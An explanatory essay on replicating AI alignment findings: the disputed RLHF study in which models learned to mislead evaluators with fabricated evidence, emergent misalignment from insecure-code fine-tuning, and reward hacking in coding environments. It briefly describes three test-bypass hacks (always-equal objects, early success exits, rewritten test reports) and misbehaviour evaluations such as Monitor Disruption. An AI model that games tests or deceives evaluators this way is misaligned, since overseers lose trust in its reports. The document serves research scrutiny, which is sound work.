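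The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. On QuALITY, it used two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt and compare two models' replies. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. The team chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, close to the 0.63 between two people's judgments.

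For the main study, 35 freelancers judged the QuALITY answers, with the passage on screen and three minutes per question. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run their own tests. In each setup, the evaluators rated answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers judged correct, before and after |
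|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed, but approval rose. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the result as an example, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. A score near 50% on 250 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so this drop is not evidence of a real decline. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

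The last column counts only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The sampling procedure implies about 100 of these per setup. With one rating each, the increases have standard errors of about 7 points, so the QuALITY increases are about 3.5 standard errors and the programming increase is 2.7. Chance in the ratings probably doesn't explain increases this large. But the comparison uses only one trained model per reward, so it can't be used to estimate how much the results vary with the training seed.

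Wen's team also reported that before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterward, it defended wrong answers with consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

As a control, the team trained models with correctness itself as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. The team concluded that the flaws in the training reward cause the misleading behavior and that its PPO code works.

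### What the training code left out

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had planned to build on this work but instead examined it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), which appeared in the ICLR 2026 blog track. A version on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI safety and related subjects, is dated December 1, 2025.

The three became suspicious because, after PPO, a model would give the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. Even the SFT model that Wen's team had published, the starting point for PPO, chose B 88.5% of the time, which the team had not known.

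Chandna and colleagues found in the code that the policy's prompt included only the beginning of the story, under a limit of 482 tokens, which is less than a tenth of an average passage. To estimate the effect, they gave GPT-4o the full story, the shortened one, the question and both options, and asked whether the shortened story was enough to determine the answer. It was not enough for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. These percentages depend on GPT-4o's judgment, though it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

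The reward models received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer with its argument, but no part of the story. The task-specific reward model did not see the story either during its own training or when it scored answers during PPO.

The paper does not mention the 482-token limit. Chandna and colleagues write that it also never mentions the story's absence from the reward models' input, but a table in the paper's appendix lists the inputs to each stage of training and leaves the story out of the reward models' rows. The table also leaves the story out of the policy's rows, even though the code gives the policy part of it. A careful reader could therefore have taken the omission for shorthand, and nothing in the main text corrects that impression.

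### How missing text rewards persuasive guessing

Suppose a question is about the end of a story, but the policy has only the first page. Whichever answer it picks will be right about half the time, but it can still choose how to argue for that answer. A cautious argument would admit that the evidence is thin, while a confident one might include a made-up quotation. The table gives hypothetical scores for both arguments from two reward models, one that doesn't have the story and one that can check quotations against it.

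| Reward model | Guess | Cautious argument | Invented quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the story | Right | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Without the story | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the story | Right | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| With the story | Wrong | 0.1 | −0.5 |

Without the story, the invented quotation scores 0.8 and the cautious argument 0.2, whether or not the guess is right, so PPO makes invented quotations more likely. With the story, the invented quotation averages −0.1 and the cautious argument 0.4, so PPO makes invented quotations less likely. In the first two rows, the policy's choice of letter doesn't affect the score, so training doesn't correct a habit of always answering B.

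Giving the story to the reward model alone would not have been enough. It would have discouraged inventions, but the policy still could not have learned to answer questions about pages that were missing from its prompt. If it had answered every answerable validation question correctly and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would have been

0.136 + 0.864 / 2 = 0.57

or somewhat higher if the shortened stories contained useful hints. Wen's policy scored about 52% before PPO and 50% afterward. A finding that RLHF "barely increases correctness" is less surprising when the most that training could add was about 5 points.

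The order of the output may also have contributed. Under the original prompt, the model gave its answer before its argument, so it could only use the argument to defend a choice it had already made.

### Three training runs

Chandna and colleagues tested their diagnosis on QuALITY with the general reward model. They first ran the published code nearly unchanged, then rebuilt the experiment with full stories for both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2, the original model, accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000. They also rewrote the prompts to ask the policy to reason before answering. Finally, they kept the new model and prompts but restored the original cuts to the stories.

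| Run | Model | Stories | Prompts | Accuracy after PPO | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published setup | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | Original | About 50%, slightly lower than before | Yes |
| Rebuilt setup | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Complete for both | New | Above 70% | No |
| Rebuilt setup with cuts | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | New | Near chance | No |

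Here "reward hacking" means that the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell. The first run reproduced that pattern from the original paper, but the score and accuracy both rose in the rebuilt setup.

The size of the gain in the rebuilt setup is uncertain. The appendix shows accuracy rising from 36% to 70%, while a note elsewhere gives 49% before PPO and 72% after. With two options, 36% is worse than guessing. That figure may include unfinished answers, since the researchers report that early in training the model sometimes ran out of tokens before answering. By either account, accuracy ended at 70% or more, far above what the shortened stories should allow.

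### What the runs can and cannot separate

The clearest comparison is between the two Llama 3.1 runs, which used the same model and prompts. Cutting the text again lowered accuracy from above 70% to near chance. Although there was only one run of each kind, the difference is about 20 points and has a mechanism that predicts it, so this is fairly strong evidence that missing text kept the policy from learning to answer correctly. Because the researchers changed both together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the policy's shortened story and how much from the reward model's missing one.

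The comparison between the published setup and the rebuilt setup with cuts is much harder to interpret. Reward hacking disappeared in the rebuilt setup even with the cuts restored, so the cuts alone did not produce it. The researchers had changed the base model and the prompts, and had retuned the learning rate and the KL penalty for the new model. Any of these changes could explain the difference. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the new model and the new prompts separately, but argue that the original result looks fragile either way.

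The new prompts describe a fact checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, depending on whether the words occur in the story, and tell the reward model not to trust unverified ones. If those marks remained when the researchers restored the cuts, the reward model could recognize an invented quotation even without the story. The run would then have kept a safeguard that the published setup lacked, and the absence of reward hacking would be weak evidence about the effect of the cuts.

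The re-examination also uses a stricter definition of reward hacking than the original claim. Wen and colleagues predicted that the training score would rise without a matching gain in correctness, and that people would be misled as a result. A policy whose arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed near 50% would fit that prediction, but the re-examination would not count it as reward hacking because its definition requires accuracy to fall. Human ratings of the answers could settle whether the arguments became more persuasive, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

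They did not test the task-specific reward model, whose input had the same gap, or the programming task. They explain that each run with full stories took about three days on eight A100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, and that their academic budget could not cover the missing experiment. Two more runs with the cuts, one using Llama 3.1 and the original prompts and the other using Llama 2 and the new prompts, would begin to separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts. Ratings might cost less than the training runs. Wen's team paid $1.50 to $3 per QuALITY judgment, so one judgment for each of 500 answers would cost at most $1,500, not counting recruiting and training evaluators.

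### The programming result

The paper's programming results are less vulnerable to this criticism. Chandna and colleagues found that prompts were limited to 384 tokens, which cut off the problem description in roughly 30% to 35% of cases. The same limit applied to the programs the policy wrote, and they suggest this may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check. Wen's team had presented such code, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, as one way RLHF misled evaluators.

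That explanation is plausible but untested. The control trained on correctness is some evidence against it. Evaluators judged that control's programs with more confidence and better calibration, so if it had the same token limits, the limits alone did not make programs misleading. In the LessWrong version of the re-examination, its authors write that they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming effect. The original paper also discloses the main weakness of the programming reward, its reliance on two easy tests, so readers could judge how realistic the reward was. The statistical evidence is weaker for the programming task, though, which had ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049 for the rise in their error rates, just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

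### The authors' reply

Wen's team replied in a section of the LessWrong version. The ICLR blog track version gives only brief statements of the team's position, so people who read only that version miss much of the defense.

According to the reply, the team deliberately used flawed reward models but did not intend the policy to deceive human evaluators. The team never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception, or explicitly rewarded deception. It argues that an exploitable reward does not make the resulting behavior intentional, since human preference models and automatic text metrics are exploitable too. The people in the study also differed considerably from the reward model, and the policy misled them even though they had the passage and could check it.

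The team withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate realistic supervision, in which people don't have time to check a long document. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,800 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but the evaluators had only three minutes. Their error rates of 41% to 43% before RLHF suggest that they did only a little better than guessing, even with the passage in front of them. A reward model trained on such judgments would have learned little about correctness.

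On the shortened stories, the team replied that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning frameworks, including the one it used. It accepted that leading companies may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but said many others still face the problem.

The code of trlx, the framework in question, supports the general point. It sets the prompt limit by subtracting the maximum answer length from the total length, which gives 768 − 384 = 384 tokens in the programming task. According to trlx's *Pipelines and Rollout Store*, the library then truncates any longer prompt from the right. Another framework, verl, raises an error by default when a prompt is too long, and users have to choose truncation themselves, according to its *Config Explanation*.

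The experiment's own code, not the library, set the 482-token limit for QuALITY by shortening the story when it built the prompt. Llama 2 can accept 4,096 tokens, about 8.5 times as many. That limit would still have cut many passages, but far less severely.

### The facts and their interpretation

Neither team disputes that the policy received shortened stories and the reward models received no stories. They disagree about whether this training was a "standard RLHF pipeline", as the paper's abstract calls it.

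The argument about hurried judges works better as a defense of imperfect rewards in general than as a defense of this particular experiment. Even in three minutes, a person can search a passage for a suspicious quotation, which a reward model can't do without the passage. The paper also reports that the human judgments used to train the task-specific reward model came from people who had no time limit. Wen's first author pointed out to Chandna's team that those people could not read the full story either, but the earlier study had given them other help, including debates between models and a tool that verified quotations.

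The defense is even weaker for the general reward model. Chatbot Arena users compare replies to prompts they wrote, so they know what material the models were given. The experiment, however, applied a reward model trained on these comparisons to questions whose source text was missing. Limits on human attention also don't explain why the stories in the policy's own prompt were shortened.

In the reply, Wen's team calls its work a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately build with some flaw to study it. That reasonably describes the experiment, but the team made a stronger claim in the paper. It contrasted its approach with rewards that other researchers had designed to be hacked, and wrote that U-Sophistry "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices".

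The QuALITY result still supports a narrower claim. When PPO trains a policy that usually lacks the text needed to answer, against a reward model that lacks the text needed to check the answer, the policy can learn to produce arguments that mislead people, even those who have the passage. Wen's human study is good evidence for this, and the re-examination does not contradict it. The experiment offers little evidence on how often this happens when both models have the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues also consider the underlying risk plausible, noting that optimizing for feedback from users, rather than paid annotators, has already led production systems to mislead people.

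### A hidden detail in public code

This is a case of under-reporting. No library change between the original experiment and the re-examination explains the dispute, and the published code reproduced the original training pattern. A frozen copy of the 2024 software would also have reproduced it, without revealing why it occurred. The cuts could have been a silent bug or a deliberate implementation detail, because the code cannot show what the team intended. In either case, one sentence stating how long the policy's prompt was and what the reward model's prompt contained would have let readers assess the claim. By comparison, OpenAI's rule for shortening Reddit posts usually left most of a post in place.

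Public code made the check possible. The training curves alone gave no reason to suspect missing text, because reward rose while accuracy stayed flat, as the hypothesis predicted. The published SFT model also helped, because its preference for B showed that the problem began before PPO.

However, the release did not include the code for SFT, so Chandna's team wrote their own version from general descriptions by Wen's team. The resulting policy started slightly less accurate than the original, which Chandna's team believes is mostly because they did little to optimize SFT. Some of the sample programming solutions used for SFT also exceed 384 tokens, and without the original code it is unclear whether they were cut off. If they were, the model learned from incomplete programs before reinforcement learning began.

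Wen's team has released the final programming model on a page titled *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Outsiders could now test part of the programming result without training a model, by having new evaluators judge the released model's programs. No such study appears to be public, nor does any independent repeat of the QuALITY study or further reply from Wen's team.

Researchers continue to build on the paper. In November 2026, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) called it the closest prior result and relied on one of its secondary findings. Wen's team had trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Probes of this kind detect deliberately planted misbehavior almost perfectly, but this one did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. The citation study uses that finding to interpret a possible failure of its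 own probe as a failure to transfer between tasks, not as proof that the model has no internal signal of fabrication. Chandna's team did not test the probe, so its measured performance stands. The explanation that unintended deception differs from intended deception inside the model is less secure, because it depends on the label that the two teams dispute.

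## Repeating experiments on misalignment caused by training

Outsiders could trace the disputed finding about RLHF to text missing from the prompts because the code was public. When a company keeps its model and training software private, outsiders can only build a similar setup and see whether the same behavior appears. Several groups have done this to test claims that narrow training, or training in which a model learns to cheat, causes misbehavior on unrelated tasks.

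Betley and colleagues reported the best-known example in 2025, and *Nature* later published it as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw. Afterward, about 20% of its answers to eight questions unrelated to code were misaligned, and some expressed a wish to harm people. They called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

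Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described another way training can cause misalignment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their models learned reward hacking, which here means making a program's tests pass without solving the problem, in coding environments (tasks with automatic scoring) that Anthropic used for real training. The models then misbehaved on unrelated evaluations.

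If someone repeats an experiment in which training caused misalignment and finds no misalignment, the original claim may be false, it may hold only for some models or settings, or the repetition may have gone wrong.

### Insecure code, one change at a time

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) first repeated one of Betley's experiments on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In the repeat, 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.7% in the original. With 400 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.3% to 10.1%, so the result is consistent with the original.

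After showing that their software could detect the effect, Drake and Eberstadt switched to the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B and varied the training. Betley's team had used LoRA, in which a number called the rank sets the size of the added matrices. Drake and Eberstadt compared rank-32 LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, using the same data and prompt template for both. The table shows misaligned answers as a share of all answers.

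| What changed | Versions compared | Misaligned answers | Seeds per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | LoRA; full fine-tuning | 3.4%; 0.3% | 4 |
| LoRA rank | 1; 8; 32; 64 | 10.4%; 7.4%; 5.1%; 1.3% | 1 |
| Template | Plain text; the model's chat template | 4.8%; 2.1% | 1 |
| Data, with full fine-tuning | Insecure code; bad medical advice | about 0%; about 22% | 1 |
| Scoring, in the repeat of Betley's recipe | Code answers counted; not counted | 4.8%; 4.0% | 1 |

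The evidence is strongest for the training method. LoRA and full fine-tuning initially also differed in learning rate, training script and hardware, so Drake and Eberstadt reran LoRA with the script and learning rate of full fine-tuning, on the same type of GPU. The gap remained, at 3.5% to 0.1%, but it may not extend to other models or data. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice caused substantial misalignment, and in versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, LoRA on insecure code caused little at any rank.

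The comparisons that used only one seed are less certain. LoRA produced the effect in four of five seeds, but in the fifth the rate was 0.1%, the same as after training on secure code. A researcher who had run only that seed would have reported a failure. The results vary more between seeds than between the two templates, so the template's effect could be noise.

### How common the effect is in open models

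*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the GPT-4o result and then tested 12 open models with two seeds each. A model counted as emergently misaligned if training on insecure code made its answers significantly worse than training on secure code did. Two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard on both seeds. Three models met it on one seed, and seven on neither.

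The cutoff makes the models look more different than they are. On a 10-point scale, Qwen3-235B passed on its weaker seed with a gap of 1.02, while Llama-3.1-70B failed on one seed with a gap of 0.99. Each run also had only 43 updates of 128 examples, whereas Drake and Eberstadt used 750 updates of 8 examples. Schreiber and Goldstein themselves found that misalignment appears late, after a model has mostly learned the task, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that it mostly rises as training loss falls. Some models that showed no effect might therefore have shown one with longer training.

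The rate of misaligned answers also depends on the choice of questions. Betley's team had picked the eight main questions after seeing interesting answers to them. GPT-4o's rate was 20% on those eight questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. A referee noted in *Nature*'s *Peer Review File* that every other model had a rate of about 3% or less on the 48 questions.

Low rates of misalignment are easy to miss in a small sample. In *Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2*, a researcher working alone trained the small model Gemma 2 2B on bad medical advice and found no misalignment in 40 answers. But a model that gives misaligned answers 7% of the time would still give none in 40 about one time in 18 (0.93^40 = 0.055).

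Other training data produce a much clearer effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports small models that were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% in earlier work. The effect is therefore real, although the original method produces it only weakly in most open models. Newer models may also be less susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a November 2026 benchmark of eight open models, found that the two most recent were the least susceptible, and found virtually no susceptibility in Qwen3.8-27B. Someone who repeats an old experiment on a current model may therefore find nothing even if the original result was correct.

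Sometimes the main effect reproduces but a related claim does not. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-14B misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model, and more risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

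### An attempt with 4-bit adapters

The same researcher had earlier tried Betley's recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, storing each of the model's weights in 4 bits to save memory. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* reports that 18% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, 12% after training on secure code and 3% without either. But 57% of the answers after training on insecure code were themselves code. When asked how to make a quick buck, the model wrote a web application, and the judge often counted security flaws in such programs as misalignment. Without the code answers, the gap between training on insecure and secure code largely disappeared.

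According to the write-up, 4-bit weights, or LoRA itself, may have suppressed the effect. LoRA is an unlikely cause, since Betley's team used it with the same rank, and Drake and Eberstadt found more misalignment with it than without it. The 4-bit format may be the cause, but the attempt also changed the training setup and the scoring, so it cannot isolate the format's effect. *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced training LoRA on 4-bit weights, found that this method matched 16-bit training on academic benchmarks, but did not test for misalignment. No published experiment appears to compare the two formats on emergent misalignment with everything else fixed.

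### Rebuilding Anthropic's experiment with open software

Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the reward hacking experiment in March 2026. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They talked to two of the original authors but did not have Claude's weights, Anthropic's environments or the details of its training software.

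| Part | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude | Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) |
| Tasks | Coding environments from real training | Problems from CodeContests, a public dataset |
| Reinforcement learning | Details not public | DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in a modified copy of TRL |
| Instruction training after the documents | Small set of coding transcripts from an earlier training run | 100,000 public examples |
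| Evaluations | Six, with judges partly designed for Claude | Four of the six, with one stricter judge |

AISI kept the three hacks. One defines an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected output succeeds. Another ends the program with a success code before the tests run, and the third rewrites the test report so that failures appear as passes.

As in the original, the models could learn about the hacks in two ways. In the "hints" setting, the prompt described the hacks and included a request not to use them. In the "documents" setting, the team first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic articles and blog posts about the hacks, then left the hacks out of the reinforcement learning prompts.

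The reward hacking reproduced well. With hints, all four models learned to hack for most strengths of the KL penalty. With documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. To get these results, the team switched to harder problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, could solve only about 5%, and changed settings in the documents runs to encourage exploration.

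Broad misalignment was much less consistent. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers in the four hints runs that AISI identified as the most misaligned, and in every documents run that learned to hack. Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague are tests named after the misbehavior they measure.

| Run | Published average | Betley's questions | Questions about alignment | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
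|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, Olmo 7B, β = 0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
| Hints, Olmo 7B, β = 0.02 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| Hints, Olmo 32B, β = 0 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| Hints, GPT-OSS 20B, β = 0 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
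| Documents, Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The highest average comes mostly from one test, Frame Colleague. The model with that average has a mean rate of only 4% on the other three tests. Rates on Frame Colleague also differ widely between the two seeds, at 65% for one and 39% for the other.

Although this is not reported, each published average is the sum of the four rates divided by six, so the two evaluations that AISI dropped apparently still count as zeros. Dividing by four would raise the highest average from 12.8% to about 19%. The ranking of the runs would stay the same, but anyone comparing the averages with Anthropic's needs to know which divisor each team used.

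AISI trained control models in the same way but with the hacks disabled, to separate the effect of hacking from that of reinforcement learning in general. In the documents setting, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its control. Olmo 7B had higher scores, but the evidence for it was weaker because its control had also become more misaligned.

One AISI result conflicted with the original study. Anthropic's team had reported that training on the documents alone did not increase misalignment, but AISI found that it did in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, before any reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models, but they also differed in training data, since AISI used only synthetic documents while Anthropic had also tested mixtures with ordinary text.

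### Which settings changed the outcome

With the KL penalty (β = 0.02), the models more often wrote about solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. Without it, they more often discussed the hack openly, and UK AISI saw more misalignment. In a follow-up with three seeds of Olmo 32B, AISI again found less faithful reasoning with the penalty, and about three times as much misalignment in models whose reasoning was faithful. The pattern doesn't hold for the two Olmo 7B runs with hints, which have nearly the same average with and without the penalty.

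TRL changed its default β from 0.04 to 0, which might alter the reasoning, and perhaps the misalignment, of models trained with an unchanged script. However, AISI's main experiments used β values no higher than 0.02.

The wording of the hints also mattered. Olmo 32B learned to hack most reliably from detailed descriptions in English, but the highest average in that set of runs, 8.6%, came from subtler hints with no KL penalty. With the same kind of hints and a KL penalty (β = 0.1), the average was 4.4%. These are single runs chosen for their high scores, so they don't give a reliable estimate of the effect of either the hints or the penalty.

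AISI replaced the judges because the original ones counted confused or evasive answers from open models as misaligned. For example, one marked "I do not have goals" as misaligned. The new judge, Claude Opus 4.6, flags only clear malice, deception, power-seeking or similar behavior. The change makes the comparison between the open models and their controls more believable, but it also means that lower rates than Anthropic's are not evidence of a weaker effect.

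AISI calls its project a reproduction, but it is closer to a replication because AISI changed the model, the tasks and the scoring. The results support the claim that learning to hack can make some models misbehave elsewhere, but not that this happens consistently. Others can examine the released models, data and settings, but they cannot rerun the experiment exactly because AISI's modified training code depends on internal systems and is not public. The team expects the standard version of TRL to give the same results, but doesn't report testing this.

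### Reward hacking without hints or documents

In June 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov reported a more negative result in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B in a wider range of coding environments and let the models discover the hacks themselves. Both models learned to reward hack frequently, even in some new environments, but they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six evaluations. The exception was Monitor Disruption, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

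Both models did become broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them in the style of Betley's experiment, which rules out the simplest explanation, that these models cannot become emergently misaligned. They could still respond differently to reinforcement learning. Other possible explanations are the variety of the hacks, the training settings, and the absence of documents about hacking. Documents can't be necessary, because Anthropic and AISI both saw some misalignment with hints alone, but hints, like documents, may give the model a concept of reward hacking.

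The disagreement with AISI is smaller than it first appears. GPT-OSS 120B, the only model both teams used, showed little increase in misalignment in AISI's hints setting. When AISI accidentally combined documents with hints, its average fell significantly. AISI's clearest positive results came from Olmo, which Yudelson and Ivanov did not test.

### The same direction, a different size

Tice and colleagues (2026) reported that models trained on stories and articles about misaligned AI later chose misaligned actions more often, while documents about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) repeated the experiment on a model about the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI trained the model on such documents during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and the later training for reasoning.

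OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of Tice's documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without safety training. On Tice's multiple-choice questions, the copy trained on documents about aligned AI scored highest and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI scored lowest, as expected. In the original experiment, the aligned models had scored about 75% and the misaligned ones about 60%. All three of OpenAI's copies scored much higher, and the differences between them were smaller.

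A smaller gap between higher scores does not have to mean a weaker effect. Moving from 60% to 75% doubles the odds of an aligned answer, from 1.5 to 3. If a model already scores 90%, its odds are 9, and doubling them gives

18 / (18 + 1) = 94.7%

The same change in odds produces a gap of 15 points in one model and fewer than 5 in the other. OpenAI's result could therefore reflect a weaker effect, or the same effect in a model that starts out better behaved. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which, because they don't show whether odds are the right scale for comparing the effects.

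Agreement on the order is only modest evidence that the documents influence answers to similar questions, because with one training run of each kind, three scores would fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. The result does not justify using Tice's 15 points to predict what would happen with another model.

The effect also did not extend to more realistic tests. In conversations, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one benchmark, the misaligned documents even led to better behavior. When the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI's results thus agree with Tice's on the original questions but give little reason to expect the documents to improve a deployed model.

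Scoring rules can also change the size of a result without reversing it. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) tested score thresholds from 50 to 90 for counting an answer as misaligned. The misalignment rates changed with the threshold, but the trends from before to after training stayed the same.

### Changing one part at a time

Drake and Eberstadt could interpret their low rates with full fine-tuning because they had first matched Betley's result and then changed the model and the training method in separate steps. If the effect disappears after a single change, that change is the likely cause, provided the result holds across several seeds. The same approach can explain conflicts between studies. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examined why researchers disagreed about whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents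 the effect. Much of the disagreement came from the length of the evaluation prompts, and no single property of the mixed-in data explained it.

When the original work is closed, outsiders cannot start by matching its result and have to replace many parts at once. If the results differ, a positive control can narrow down the explanations. AISI trained Olmo 32B on Betley's insecure code, and the model's average score on the misalignment evaluations rose by about 4 points, so the evaluations could detect misalignment in that model. Learning to hack raised the score to a similar level. But a control based on fine-tuning cannot reveal a fault in the reinforcement learning. Yudelson and Ivanov had trouble finding good settings for Kimi, and GPT-OSS began to produce random tokens late in training, so they do not rule out that better training would have given a different result.

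The most informative experiments would exchange one part between Anthropic's setup and AISI's.

| | Anthropic's environments | AISI's environments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Broad misalignment | No published run |
| Olmo and GPT-OSS | No published run | Inconsistent misalignment |

Both missing experiments require Anthropic's help, because training Claude in AISI's environments requires Claude's weights and training Olmo in Anthropic's environments requires access to those environments. If Claude became broadly misaligned in AISI's environments, the choice of model would probably explain most of the difference between the two studies. If Olmo became broadly misaligned in Anthropic's environments, the tasks would be the more likely cause. Both comparisons would need the same training algorithm, judge and evaluations in every run, because those also differed between the studies.

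## What a report must contain for an alignment claim to be checked

Outsiders need Anthropic's help to learn whether Claude would become misaligned in AISI's environments. Settling most of the earlier disputes required much less: a version number, one prompt exactly as the model received it, or a few more seeds. Conferences already ask authors for some of this.

### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist when they submit a paper. They answer 16 questions with yes, no or not applicable, and briefly justify each answer. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) includes a recent example. Five of the questions concern repeating the experiments: the information needed to reproduce the main results, access to code and data, training and test details, error bars or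 significance tests, and computing resources. Authors may keep their code private, but if they release it, the official guidelines call for "the exact command and environment needed to run".

*Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) describes how other venues support reproducibility. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* gives badges to papers with public code, public data or an independent reproduction, and it publishes reports by people who have reimplemented its earlier papers. EuroSys, a computer systems conference, evaluates the code and data behind its papers. However, few researchers volunteer to reproduce papers. When NeurIPS invited people to reproduce its accepted papers in 2019, it received 173 submissions for 1,427 papers. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the conference now has an official reproducibility track and welcomes replications that use AI agents.

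### How well authors comply

Asking authors for reproducibility materials changes what they submit. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites earlier evidence that more than 75% of NeurIPS submissions included these materials when a checklist prompted for them. Reviewers also judged papers with higher checklist scores to be more reproducible, though this may be because careful authors do well on both measures.

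These materials often omit software versions. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) examined the repositories of ICML 2024 papers for the two standard files that list a Python project's libraries. The combined share of repositories with these files was only 39.2%, although some of the other projects may list their libraries in a packaging file. NeurIPS asks for the two files, but its authors provided them no more often than authors at ICML or ICLR.

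The command `pip freeze` lists every installed Python package with its version number, and authors can save that list as a requirements file. They can also write the file by hand and leave out the versions. Suppose a GRPO script from January 2025 came with a file that said only "trl". Anyone who installed it that July would have trained without a KL penalty unless the script set one, because the library's default had changed.

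Other fields have the same problem. In *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026), 37.6% of 380 repositories listed their libraries and 21.6% restricted the versions. *Works on My QPU* (2026) examined 31 quantum computing papers with public code and found that the code ran for 35.5% of them. The causes of failure included missing version numbers and container recipes that specified the "latest" version of a component.

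*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) classified 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025 by what they released. A third came with code, data and model weights, 44% lacked only the weights, and 13% had no code. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with public code fell at all five conferences they studied in 2025. Missing weights are a particular problem for alignment claims, because without them an outsider has to repeat the training before testing the model's behavior.

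### One checklist answered "yes"

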